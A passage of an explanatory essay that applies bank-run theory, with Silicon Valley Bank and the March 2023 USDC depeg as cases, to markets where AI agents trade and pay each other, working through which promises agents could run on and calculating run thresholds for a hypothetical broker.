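# Sudden loss of trust among AI agents that trade with each other

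## What a run is, and how one could happen among AI agents

In an agent market, AI agents find each other, agree terms and pay with little or no human action per trade. AI agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps without constant supervision. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or firm whose money it spends. An operator runs the marketplace, payment system or registry that the agents use. Some trades settle immediately, but others leave one party holding a promise from another, such as a prepaid balance, a credit line or a delivery due next week, and that party can lose faith in the promise.

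A run happens when many parties withdraw money, credit or business at once because each expects the others to do so. Economists built the theory of runs around banks, but it applies wherever parties can leave and lose something by leaving last. In principle, that includes AI agents that trade with each other.

### Two outcomes from the same bank

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed how a sound bank can fail. In their model, people invest their savings at the first of three dates. The investments pay well if held until the third date but return only the original amount if stopped at the second. People don't know at the outset whether they will need their money early, and nobody else can check afterwards whether they did, so ordinary insurance cannot cover the risk.

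A bank can pool the savings and promise a fixed sum to anyone who asks at the second date, a little more than an investment stopped then would yield. The bank can afford this because most people wait, and their money earns the full return. As long as only those who need cash withdraw early, they get more than they would have alone, and the people who wait still get more than those who withdraw early.

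Depositors can now demand more money than the bank could raise immediately, and the bank pays them in the order they arrive. Suppose a depositor who doesn't need cash comes to expect that everyone else will withdraw. The bank would then have to liquidate all its investments and would still fall short, leaving nothing for the last to arrive, so it makes sense for the depositor to withdraw at once. If every depositor reasons this way, the expectation proves correct. The expectation that those who don't need cash will wait also proves correct if they all hold it. The same bank with the same assets therefore has two self-consistent outcomes, which economists call equilibria.

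Diamond and Dybvig allowed for many possible triggers of a run: a poor earnings report, a run at a different bank, even sunspots. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that this leaves a supervisor with very little to work on, since nobody can measure a trigger as arbitrary as sunspots or test a bank against it. The objection is fair, because the 1983 model shows that a run on a healthy bank is possible but not how likely one is.

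Runs depend on what economists call strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more attractive as more others take it. Each withdrawal uses up cash or forces a sale at a loss, which weakens the claim of everyone who stays. Much ordinary trading works the other way. When many people sell a share, its price drops, and a buyer who thinks well of the company has more reason to buy.

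A bank could remove any reason to run by promising early leavers no more than a stopped investment is worth. But Diamond and Dybvig point out that depositors might then as well hold the investments themselves, so the promise that makes the bank useful also exposes it to runs. Other businesses can be fragile in the same way. Diamond and Dybvig give the example of a firm that pays for slow projects with very short-term bonds. A lender who expects the other lenders to refuse a rollover, the renewal of a loan that has come due, may do best to refuse too, even if the firm could have repaid everyone eventually.

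### Short of cash, or short of assets

A party is illiquid if it owns enough to pay everyone eventually but lacks the cash to pay everyone now. It is insolvent if it owes more than its assets will ever be worth. An illiquid party that is pressed to pay now has to hold a fire sale, selling or cancelling assets early for less than they would yield if held. Enough of these losses can make it insolvent.

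*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sorts banks by their fundamentals, the value of what they own apart from what anyone believes about it. The weakest banks could not repay their depositors even if everybody waited, so a depositor is right to leave whatever the others do, and a run only brings forward a failure that was coming anyway. The strongest banks could repay everyone even after a forced sale of their assets, so depositors have no reason to run. A run itself causes failure only among the banks in between, which survive if depositors stay and fail if they leave.

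A holder of a promise can have two different worries. It may doubt that the other party can pay, or it may believe the other party can pay but doubt that the other holders will stay. A holder with the first worry would still leave if it knew for certain that everyone else was staying, while a holder with only the second would not. An honest audit of the other party's assets can settle the first worry without settling the second. In a real run, each worry strengthens the other, because a departing depositor might know something about the assets.

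The American record suggests that runs rarely kill solvent banks. Correia and colleagues reviewed evidence going back to 1863 and found weak fundamentals behind almost all failures, with or without a run. In the historical failures, recoveries averaged 75% of what the banks owed, and they were low even where a run had come first. That suggests most of these banks were already insolvent, unless receivership destroyed a great deal of value. Even the textbook panic looks doubtful. Later scholars found heavy exposure to falling property prices, loans to insiders and fraud at the Bank of United States, which collapsed in December 1930 and which Milton Friedman had called a "perfectly good bank".

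Solvent banks that faced runs usually survived by borrowing from other banks, raising new capital from investors, or temporarily stopping withdrawals. Many depositors were also what Correia and colleagues call "sleepy". They paid little attention and left their money where it was, which gave other depositors less reason to rush to withdraw.

These brakes slow runs on banks with human depositors, but an agent market might have neither. An agent that checks its supplier's balance before every purchase is more attentive than a sleepy depositor, and a newly founded supplier may have no peers willing to lend to it overnight. The historical record is therefore less reassuring for agents than for depositors. It is still a good reason to suspect that an agent-run business that suffers a run had something wrong with it.

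### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology firms and the venture capital funds behind them. While interest rates were low, it put a large part of their deposits into long-dated government bonds and mortgage securities, which lost value when rates rose in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bank's parent company announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Another bank, Silvergate, announced the same day that it would wind down.

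The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. They requested another $100 billion on 10 March, bringing the two-day total to roughly 85% of deposits. The bank could not pay, and California's regulator closed it that morning.

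Earlier runs on large American banks were far slower. Continental Illinois lost 30% of its deposits over ten days in 1984, and Washington Mutual lost about 10% over sixteen days in 2008, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). To explain the difference, the St. Louis Fed puts more weight on the depositors of 2023 being unusually connected with, or similar to, one another. It doubts that online banking is the explanation, because little in the record suggests that a lack of technology held depositors back in 1984 or 2008. The Federal Reserve also blames a concentrated network of venture investors and technology firms, and says social media helped spread the news.

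About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees. *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, a 2026 FDIC staff study, traced who left. The largest depositors were the most likely to run, even after accounting for their insurance coverage, while fully insured retail customers largely stayed, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*. The top 0.5% of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors held 39% of its deposits. A few large, well-informed parties can therefore account for most of a run.

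The run was partly a panic, but depositors also had reason to fear the bank's real losses. *Liquidity vs solvency in bank runs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage that compares two figures from the parent's annual report, $16.3 billion of shareholders' equity and $15.2 billion of unrealised losses on securities that the bank meant to hold to maturity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), the FDIC later estimated that it had absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that would otherwise have fallen on uninsured depositors at this bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same month.

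The losses alone do not explain the failure. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, estimate that about a tenth of American banks had larger unrecognised losses. Silicon Valley Bank was more unusual in its reliance on uninsured deposits, which funded 78% of its assets. Only 1% of banks relied on them more. The bank also does not fit Diamond and Dybvig's model neatly, because 62% of its assets were cash and securities that it could sell readily.

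Jiang and colleagues call the episode a "self-fulfilling solvency run". A bank earns money from depositors who accept low interest, and that income can keep it solvent when its assets fall in value. If those depositors leave, the bank loses the income and becomes insolvent, even though it could have survived had they stayed. Other businesses can also face a run if part of their value depends on customers staying, even if they hold only assets that are easy to sell.

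### A broker and fifteen buyers

"Sound" has two meanings below. A party that has made promises is sound if it could keep them all provided the others did not withdraw early. An agent is sound if it competently serves its principal. We cannot infer from either kind of soundness how a group of agents will behave, as a small example shows.

Fifteen firms each use a buyer agent to buy computing time. Every buyer agent has prepaid one unit of money to the same broker agent. A buyer can take its unit back at any time, or leave it until the end of the term and receive computing worth 1.114 units. To offer that return, the broker has put nearly all the money into long-term computing contracts, which lose value if it cancels them early.

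The broker is imaginary, but its numbers come from a bank-run game in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026), in which language models played the depositors.

| Broker example | Counterpart in the game of Fu and colleagues | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balances | Deposits | 15 units, one per buyer |
| Ready money | Cash | 1.125 units |
| Computing contracts | Long-term assets | 15.075 units |
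| Value of a contract at full term | Return at maturity | 1.131 per unit |
| Value of a contract on early cancellation | Early-sale price | 0.850 per unit |
| Refund on demand | Withdrawal at face value | 1.000 per unit |
| Reward for staying to the end | Promised yield | 1.114 per unit |
| Limit on refunds in one round | Processing capacity | 3.750 units |

The game lasts up to twelve rounds. In each, the broker pays refunds from cash first and then by cancelling contracts; requests above the limit lapse, and those buyers keep their balances. The broker fails at once if it cannot pay a refund that is due. It also fails if, at the end of a round, its cash and the full-term value of its remaining contracts no longer cover what it has promised the buyers who are left. It then cancels everything and shares out the proceeds in proportion to balances. (A logged decision from the original game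 shows a depositor with 0.902 units, so balances there evidently varied. The broker's buyers hold exactly one unit each.)

If all fifteen buyers wait, the contracts bring in more than the broker owes, but if the broker had to cancel every contract today, the proceeds and its cash together would not cover fifteen refunds. The broker is therefore solvent but illiquid, like the bank in the 1983 model.

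Suppose a competent buyer agent can see all of the broker's books. If it expects the other fourteen buyers to stay, it should stay too, because 1.114 units are worth more than one. If it expects them all to rush for refunds, it should try to get out as well, because staying would leave it with only a share of whatever remains after the cancellations. Both decisions serve its principal, and the same agent with the same instructions could make either. Someone who had audited the broker and tested each buyer alone would know that all sixteen parties were sound but still couldn't predict whether the broker would last the week.

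Cleverer agents would not necessarily prevent a run, because each can see that everyone gains if all stay and still leave. Knowing that the group would do better doesn't show an agent that the other fourteen will stay, and a buyer agent answers to its own principal, not to fourteen other firms. Fu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their simulations: "individually capable agents do not automatically form safe financial systems."

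A run can also happen without prepaid money. *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* (da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet, 2014) treats trust among firms and banks generally as a self-sustaining collective state. When a respected institution quickly loses several partners, the remaining ones worry and may cut their own ties as a precaution, even though its standing is still high. The motivating example is the autumn of 2008, when banks became wary of lending to one another although no war or natural disaster had destroyed anything. A seller agent with no refundable balances could lose its customers in the same way if buyer agents treat a drop in its orders as a warning.

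The fifteen buyers' expectations matter most, and software agents may differ from human savers in how they form them. Buyer agents built on the same model, with similar instructions and the same view of the broker's cash, would have much in common with the closely connected depositors of March 2023. Their similarity could lead them all to leave at once after a small piece of news, or to stay if they reason alike and each expects the others to stay.

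## Finding the promises that agents could run on

The fifteen buyers could run on their broker because it had promised each of them a full refund and could not pay them all at once. Many promises in an agent market lack that weakness. Someone protecting such a market can start by listing the promises its parties have made to each other and checking, for each one, whether its holders could gain by leaving before the others do.

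### Four questions about each promise

For each promise, the inventory should record:

- who can leave, meaning who can demand money back or stop giving credit;
- how fast they can do it;
- at what price, including fees, discounts and waiting periods;
- what is left for those who stay.

A run can happen only if buyers gain by leaving before the others. If the broker cancelled every contract, the proceeds plus its cash would come to about 13.9 units, or 0.93 for each buyer. A buyer that leaves early with a full unit therefore takes more than its share and leaves less for the rest. If the broker refunded only 0.93, each buyer could still leave at any time, but leaving would take nothing from the others, so buyers would have no reason to hurry.

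The danger of a run is greater when holders can withdraw quickly and cheaply. A holder who must give thirty days' notice, or who forfeits a tenth of its balance by withdrawing, will stay despite doubts that would lead a holder with instant, free refunds to withdraw.

Not every sudden departure is a run. A buyer that drops a supplier because another supplier is cheaper would have done so whatever the other buyers did. A firm's only lender may lose its money, but there is no other lender who could withdraw first.

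The inventory only needs to cover software that can create or discharge obligations, however simple that software is. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines the field this way. The definition includes a script with a wallet but not an assistant that only explains a risk report.

### What agents pay with in late 2026

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides an agent's purchase into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. Different companies may handle different stages, and time may pass between stages. If payment and fulfilment happen at different times, someone holds a promise until the later one is complete.

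Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with authorisation. The user signs a digital mandate, which the other companies can check before any money moves. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, notes that the protocol does not change what payment networks and card issuers do. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a user buy something during a conversation with an AI assistant. The merchant collects the money through its existing payment system.

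Card networks have their own schemes, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* presents these as extensions of existing card fraud and authorisation checks. It also acknowledges that nobody has a settled way to reverse a mistaken payment when agents pay each other thousands of times an hour. Otherwise, a purchase through AP2, ACP or a card scheme creates much the same promises as any other card purchase.

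x402 moves the money itself, usually in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that an issuer promises to keep worth one dollar. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced it in May 2025. When an agent asks a website for data, the website's server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A third company, called a facilitator, checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) and pays the fee. The newer Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and its partner Tempo, serves similar purchases and can settle in stablecoins or ordinary money.

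ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on blockchains and does not handle payments. Since January 2026, agents have been able to list an identity in these registries, and customers to rate them.

Separate add-ons provide escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), which compares the systems, names x402r and the Commerce Payments Protocol, which comes from Coinbase and the online-shop company Shopify.

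Most of these systems pass messages or move money and then have no further role in the transaction. A principal is exposed to a run mainly through the stablecoin they use, the wallet that holds it, or the bank account behind their card.

### Applying the questions

Buyers can run on a refundable prepaid balance if the seller has spent or invested the money. If the seller keeps the whole sum in cash in a separate account, even the last buyer to ask gets a full refund, so nobody needs to hurry. Holders of non-refundable credits can't get cash, but they can rush to spend their credits, and a seller with limited capacity may then have nothing left for those who waited.

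An agent's wallet can also be a prepaid balance. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that wallet platforms ordinarily hold money for many customers' agents and top up each agent from a single treasury. A principal who uses such a platform needs to know whether the treasury holds enough to cover everything the platform owes.

**Credit for services delivered before payment.** A seller that delivers first becomes a lender. Under x402, the loan can last only moments. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that the seller's server prepares the requested material before or while the payment settles on the blockchain. A dishonest buyer can use this gap to steal the material, but the loan ends before sellers could react to one another.

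Longer credit is more dangerous. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* mentions a deferred payment scheme from the internet company Cloudflare, and any such scheme lets unpaid bills build up. Suppose a buyer agent owes twenty sellers for a month of services and expects enough income next week to pay them all. If several sellers demand immediate payment, the buyer has less cash for the others, so each seller has a reason to cut off credit before the rest do. The buyer is in the same position as Diamond and Dybvig's firm with its short-term bonds.

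**Escrow and posted bonds.** A spot purchase settled through escrow cannot suffer a run. The money backs only that trade, so a buyer loses nothing if every other buyer cancels. This depends on the escrow holder keeping each trade's money separate. If the holder pools the money and lends it out, it can suffer a run just as a broker can. Escrow in a stablecoin is also only as safe as the stablecoin.

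A posted bond is money that a seller agent deposits and forfeits if it cheats. A separate bond for each trade works like escrow. But if one bond of 10 units backs promises worth 100, the first claimants can empty it. A rumour of cheating then gives every customer a reason to file a claim immediately.

**Reputation scores and credentials.** A reputation score holds no money for agents to withdraw. An agent can stop relying on a score at any time, and may avoid a bad trade by stopping early, but this takes nothing from the agents that still rely on it. The same is true of credentials, such as a certificate that an agent has passed a security audit. If the auditor turns out to have been careless, all the certificates it issued lose their value together. Reputation still matters for runs because a damaged score can prompt customers to call in the seller's other promises.

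| Promise | Who can leave, and how fast | What a leaver gets | What is left for the others | Is a run possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable prepaid balance, money invested | Buyers, at once | Full refund | Less after each refund | Yes |
| Refundable prepaid balance, money kept in full | Buyers, at once | Full refund | Full refunds | No |
| Stablecoin | Any holder by selling, some by redeeming | Market price, or one dollar | The remaining reserves | Yes, if the issuer can lose or be cut off from reserves |
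| Credit to a buyer agent | Sellers, when a bill falls due or at the next order | Payment in full | A buyer with less cash | Yes, if it owes many sellers |
| Escrow for one purchase | The buyer, if the seller does not deliver | Its own money | No change | No |
| One bond behind many promises | Customers, as fast as they can file claims | Compensation | A smaller bond | Yes |
| Reputation score or credential | Anyone who relies on it, at once | Nothing | No change | No |
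| Uninsured bank deposit | Depositors, or agents with access | Face value | A weaker bank | Yes |
| Insured bank deposit | Depositors, or agents with access | Face value | Face value, from the insurer if necessary | Little reason to run |

### USDC in March 2023

Nearly all x402 trade depends on USDC, a stablecoin that the American company Circle issues. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain research firm TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the value had settled in USDC. Circle keeps reserves in cash and short-term government debt, and redeems coins for a dollar each, but only for its direct customers, mostly businesses. Everyone else has to sell coins on an exchange for whatever a buyer will pay.

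In March 2023 Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, had part of its cash at Silicon Valley Bank. On Thursday 9 March it joined the run on the bank and ordered transfers out, but the bank had not processed them when the regulator closed it the next morning. That evening Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was still at the bank. Circle's redemptions depended on banking hours, and Coinbase paused its own conversions between USDC and dollars, so holders who wanted to get out over the weekend had to sell their USDC on the market. On Saturday its price fell to about 87 cents.

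The possible loss explains only part of that price. Even if Circle had never recovered any of the $3.3 billion, its other reserves would have covered about 92 cents per coin. But holders who redeemed early at a full dollar would have pushed the loss onto those who stayed. If Circle had redeemed half the coins this way, it would have had $16.7 billion left to back the other $20 billion of coins, or a little over 83 cents each. Some sellers may also have needed dollars before Monday, or feared that Circle would lose deposits at other banks.

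Circle promised on Saturday to cover any shortfall from its own resources. On Sunday evening the American authorities announced that all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would have their money the next day, and by Monday USDC was trading close to a dollar again. Circle redeemed several billion dollars' worth of coins over the following days. The reserves lost nothing at the bank, so anyone who had sold at 87 cents took a 13% loss that they could have avoided by waiting.

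x402 did not exist then, but it is easy to see what such a weekend would mean for its users. A seller that kept charging its posted price in USDC would collect up to 13% less in dollars. A seller agent that noticed would raise its prices or refuse the coin, and each refusal would make the coin less useful to whoever still held it. Agents that owe each other nothing could thus all be caught in a run on the money they use.

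### When buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad

Trade can also stop without a run. George Akerlof explained one way in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers don't. Suppose the cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who will not pay $1,000 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car left is still worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

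Buyer agents face a similar difficulty if they have to choose sellers from the ERC-8004 registries. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one working service address.

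The ratings were worse. The median cost of posting a fake rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. Raters also used scales that could not be compared. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as probable fake identities acting together. Once they removed those reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid rating left. A third registry, meant for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on any of the three chains.

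These findings describe conditions in which a freeze could occur, but do not show that one has. A good seller on these registries may struggle to prove it is good, and a buyer agent that learns how easy the ratings are to fake has reason to discount all of them, including the honest ones.

A freeze and a run may look alike on a chart of daily trade. In a freeze, buyers stop placing new orders, and each would stop even if it knew that all the others would go on buying. Nobody gains by stopping first, so there is no rush. In a run, holders call in promises that already exist, and many would not do so if they were sure that the others would hold on to theirs. To distinguish the two, an operator can check whether refund requests and demands for early payment are rising, or whether only new orders are falling.

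The remedies differ too. Reliable inspection, or escrow that pays only on delivery, can restart a frozen market because it addresses what worries the buyers. Neither would have helped the fifteen buyers, who could already see all of the broker's books. A long freeze can still lead to a run, since a seller that loses new orders may lose the income it needs to keep its old promises.

### How much real trade there is

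Raw payment counts can overstate how much agents trade. Ling and colleagues found 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. Because facilitators pay the transaction fees, a company can inflate the count at almost no cost by sending money back and forth between its own wallets. The fees for all these payments came to about $356,000.

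Agents normally make automated, frequent and identical payments, so these usual signs of fake trading are of little use. Ling and colleagues therefore traced where the money ended up. In 21% of payments, it returned to the same wallet or circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets that had linked funding or suspiciously similar addresses. Some of these payments may be legitimate bookkeeping by wallet platforms, but they are not sales to outsiders. The remaining 15% might be independent trade.

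Clearly fictitious payments made up 54% of the total value, which leaves at most $20.3 million of independent trade. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name, so the true amount is somewhere between those two figures. The supply side suggests that the market is thin. Coinbase's main catalogue advertised 25,163 paid resources on Base, but the payments for all of them went to 811 addresses, of which only 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

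Hodge reached a similar result with a different method, starting from $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. About half remained after Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that half looked like it came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. Hodge estimates that agents spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the lower, stricter end of that range. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would miss an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price, so the true figure may be higher.

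Other counts are more favourable. Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, reports $15.0 million of x402 payments up to 21 April 2026, after excluding identified fake and test activity, and about $25,000 in the Machine Payments Protocol's first few weeks. Four Pillars (2026), a crypto research firm, cites Artemis data in which the artificial share of x402 transactions fell from around 90% to the 20% range, and sees this as a sign of real economic activity. Ling and colleagues also estimate that about a fifth of payments are clearly fictitious. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how each source counts payments that stay within a linked group.

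Card-based purchases are harder to observe. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech in June, that consumers and merchants had so far mostly used agents for recommendations, while humans still made the payments.

Trade on this scale could not threaten USDC, which had about $40 billion in reserves even in 2023, though the agents do depend on the coin. To judge the risk of a run, an operator needs to know how much is outstanding at any moment in prepaid balances, unpaid bills and shared bonds. Payment totals don't show this, since a market with modest daily trade could still hold large sums in its wallets.

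### Deposits that agents could move

The largest sums that agents might be able to move are in banks. Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn no interest, according to the Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) had already described AI tools that could move deposits instantly between banks based on criteria the customer sets, such as interest or how safe each bank seems.

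The idea drew wider attention in September 2026, when the investment firm Apollo published a note titled *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* Apollo suggested that assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon move household cash from checking accounts that pay 0.1% on average to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5.0%. Apollo sells investment products to savers, so it has a financial interest in the matter.

Such a sweep is not in itself a run, because a better rate is worth having whatever other depositors do. It could become one in the way Jiang and colleagues described for Silicon Valley Bank. Each customer who leaves for a higher rate removes some of the income that keeps the bank solvent, which weakens the claims of the uninsured depositors who stay.

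Politicians and central bankers are already worried. Banking Dive reports that Representative Bill Foster told American bank regulators on 4 June 2026 that they were not prepared for an "agentic AI bank run", and that with agents Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds. The most detailed official warning so far is *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), a speech that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave on 16 November to a conference of researchers on AI in finance.

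*Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes Barr as saying that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts, and that the banks could not verify that the agents were genuine or that the customers had consented. Barr also warned that in times of stress, agents could detect differences in yield or signs of instability and move money at once, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes", faster than banks or regulators could respond.

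Barr's observation about customer accounts is evidence that agents are trying to get into them, but not that they have moved deposits on any scale. The warning about minutes concerns what could happen. Barr also said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

Sceptics had answered Apollo's version of the argument the month before. In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, Crosman (2026) reported in American Banker that technical hurdles and depositor inertia made it unlikely that Muse or any other agent would soon move all consumers' deposits out of their banks. In *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, Vigna (2026) wrote that Apollo's chief economist might be premature, "but he's not that premature".

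Banks are deliberately creating some of the technical hurdles. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that American banks were limiting AI agents' access to accounts by the end of October. They have reason to be careful, because a bank that sees a login must decide whether it comes from a thief or from the customer's own agent. Speakers raised this problem in June in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

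But a bank can also lower a barrier it has put up, and competition gives it a reason to. JPMorgan Chase's Smart Cash tool aims to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products, according to PYMNTS. That money stays with JPMorgan, but a customer who gets used to the service may well want an agent that also looks at other banks.

Inertia is a weaker defence in the long term, because agents are meant to save people effort. But households still have to set up an agent and trust it with their savings, so the sceptics are probably right about most consumers for now.

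Their argument covers only part of the danger, because it concerns all consumers' deposits and a run can happen without all consumers taking part. The large depositors most likely to leave Silicon Valley Bank were ready to move their money even without agents. A few corporate treasurers who give agents standing authority to move uninsured balances could matter more to a bank than a million households with Muse. A bank's inventory should therefore begin with the uninsured money that an agent can transfer without a person's approval.

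## Calculating when a sound party would be run on

An inventory lists the promises agents could run on, but it doesn't show how close any of them is to a run. That depends on how many holders can leave before the rest start to lose, and on how likely a holder must think such a loss is before leaving becomes its better choice. Both numbers are easy to calculate for the broker and its fifteen buyers.

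### The ninth refund

Fu and colleagues' game runs over several rounds. A version with a single decision is easier to work out by hand, though its results are not theirs. In this version, all buyers decide once, at the same time, whether to ask for a refund. The broker pays refunds one by one. If a refund leaves it insolvent, it stops paying refunds, cancels its remaining contracts and divides the proceeds equally among the buyers it has not yet paid.

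At the start, the broker has 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 contracts worth 1.131 each at full term, for a total of 18.175 units. If everyone stays, it will owe 15 × 1.114, or 16.710 units. The difference of 1.465 units is its cushion.

The broker pays the first refund from cash, which makes the cushion slightly bigger because one unit removes a debt of 1.114. The second refund uses up the cash. From the third onwards, the broker has to cancel 1.176 contracts to raise one unit, and those contracts would have been worth 1.331 at full term. Each of these refunds therefore costs 0.217 more than the debt it removes. After eight refunds, the cushion is 0.104. After the ninth, the remaining 5.810 contracts would yield 6.571 at full term, but the broker owes the last six buyers 6.684. It is insolvent, and cancelling all the remaining contracts would give each of the six 0.823 units.

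The shortfall is tiny. If the rules let the broker keep operating to the end of the term, the six buyers would receive 1.095 units each, nearly the full promise and more than a refund. Most of their loss comes from the forced closure rather than the nine departures before it. With an orderly wind-down, staying would be better than a refund until the eleventh departure.

### How sure a buyer has to be

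A buyer that leaves gets one unit, while one that stays gets 1.114 if the broker survives and 0.823 if the broker fails. If *p* is the chance of failure, staying is worth 1.114 − 0.291*p* on average, which equals one when *p* is about 0.39. A buyer whose principal cares only about the average should therefore leave if it estimates the chance of failure at more than about 39%.

To estimate that chance, the buyer needs a belief about how many of the other fourteen will leave. If the buyer stays, the broker fails when nine or more of them leave. Suppose the buyer has no idea how many will, and gives equal weight to every number from zero to fourteen. The broker fails in six of those fifteen cases, so the chance of failure is 40%. That is just above the break-even, so the buyer leaves.

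A margin of less than one percentage point can't support much, and this one assumes that a buyer who asks for a refund always gets it. The broker pays only nine. If all fifteen ask and the order is random, each has a 60% chance of being paid in full, and a buyer that expects any failure to go this way should leave only if it thinks the chance of failure is above 52%. Under the belief that gives every number equal weight, the chance of getting paid in a failure averages 73%, which puts the break-even at 47%, and the buyer stays. A buyer fast enough to be sure of a place among the first nine still has the original break-even of 39%, and leaves.

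The queue also means that a buyer gains most from asking for a refund, 0.159 units on average, when exactly nine others ask. When all fourteen ask, the gain drops to 0.106 because more buyers compete for the same nine refunds. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, point out that standard bank-run models share this feature. In those models, the incentive to withdraw peaks when withdrawals are just enough to bankrupt the bank, so strategic complementarity holds up to that point and then weakens.

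In the original game, the limit on refunds allows only three full balances to be refunded per round, so nine buyers need at least three rounds to leave. Buyers see the damage after each round and can decide again. The one-decision version leaves this out, so it can't show whether the pause between rounds would calm or frighten the remaining buyers.

### Changing the broker's terms

Fu and colleagues also set up their game with tighter terms, which cut a contract's full-term value to 1.080 and its cancellation price to 0.750, and with easier terms, which raise the full-term value to 1.180 and the cash to 1.500. The same arithmetic gives very different tipping points. The last row of the table keeps the original terms but adds an exit fee, so a buyer who leaves gets 0.95 units. As in the first calculation, a buyer who asks is sure to be paid.

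| Terms | Refund that makes the broker insolvent | Left for each buyer who stayed | Leave if the chance of failure is above | Chance of failure if every number of leavers is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ninth | 0.823 | 39% | 40% |
| Tighter | Fourth | 0.766 | 33% | 73% |
| Easier | Twelfth | 0.771 | 33% | 20% |
| Original, with a 5% exit fee | Thirteenth | 0.794 | 51% | 13% |

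A buyer with the equal-weights belief should leave under the tighter terms, even if it has to queue, and stay under the easier terms. The break-even is the same under both, so nearly all of the difference comes from how many departures the broker can survive. If an operator can calculate only one number for each promise, it should probably be that number of departures.

The exit fee changes both numbers, because it makes leaving less attractive and keeps money in the broker for those who stay. Goldstein and Pauzner prove a general version of this for banks: the more a bank pays depositors who leave early, the wider the range of conditions in which depositors run. If the bank pays early leavers only what a liquidated investment is worth, depositors run only when closing the investments early is the right thing to do.

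### A method for other promises

The broker's health was fixed and visible to everyone, but most parties' health varies, and an operator would like to know how healthy a party must be to avoid a run. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues calculate this for a mutual fund whose investors can redeem their shares early.

The fund has *N* investors with one share each. Of these, *A* are active and choose whether to redeem now or wait, while the rest always wait. Redeeming pays one unit. To raise that unit, the fund has to sell assets worth 1 + λ, where λ measures how illiquid they are. Whatever remains earns a return of *R* × θ, where θ stands for the fund's fundamentals and lies between 0 and 1. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who waits receives:

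(*N* − *W*(1 + λ)) / (*N* − *W*) × *R* × θ

The fraction is the share of a waiting investor's stake that survives the forced sales. It shrinks as more investors redeem.

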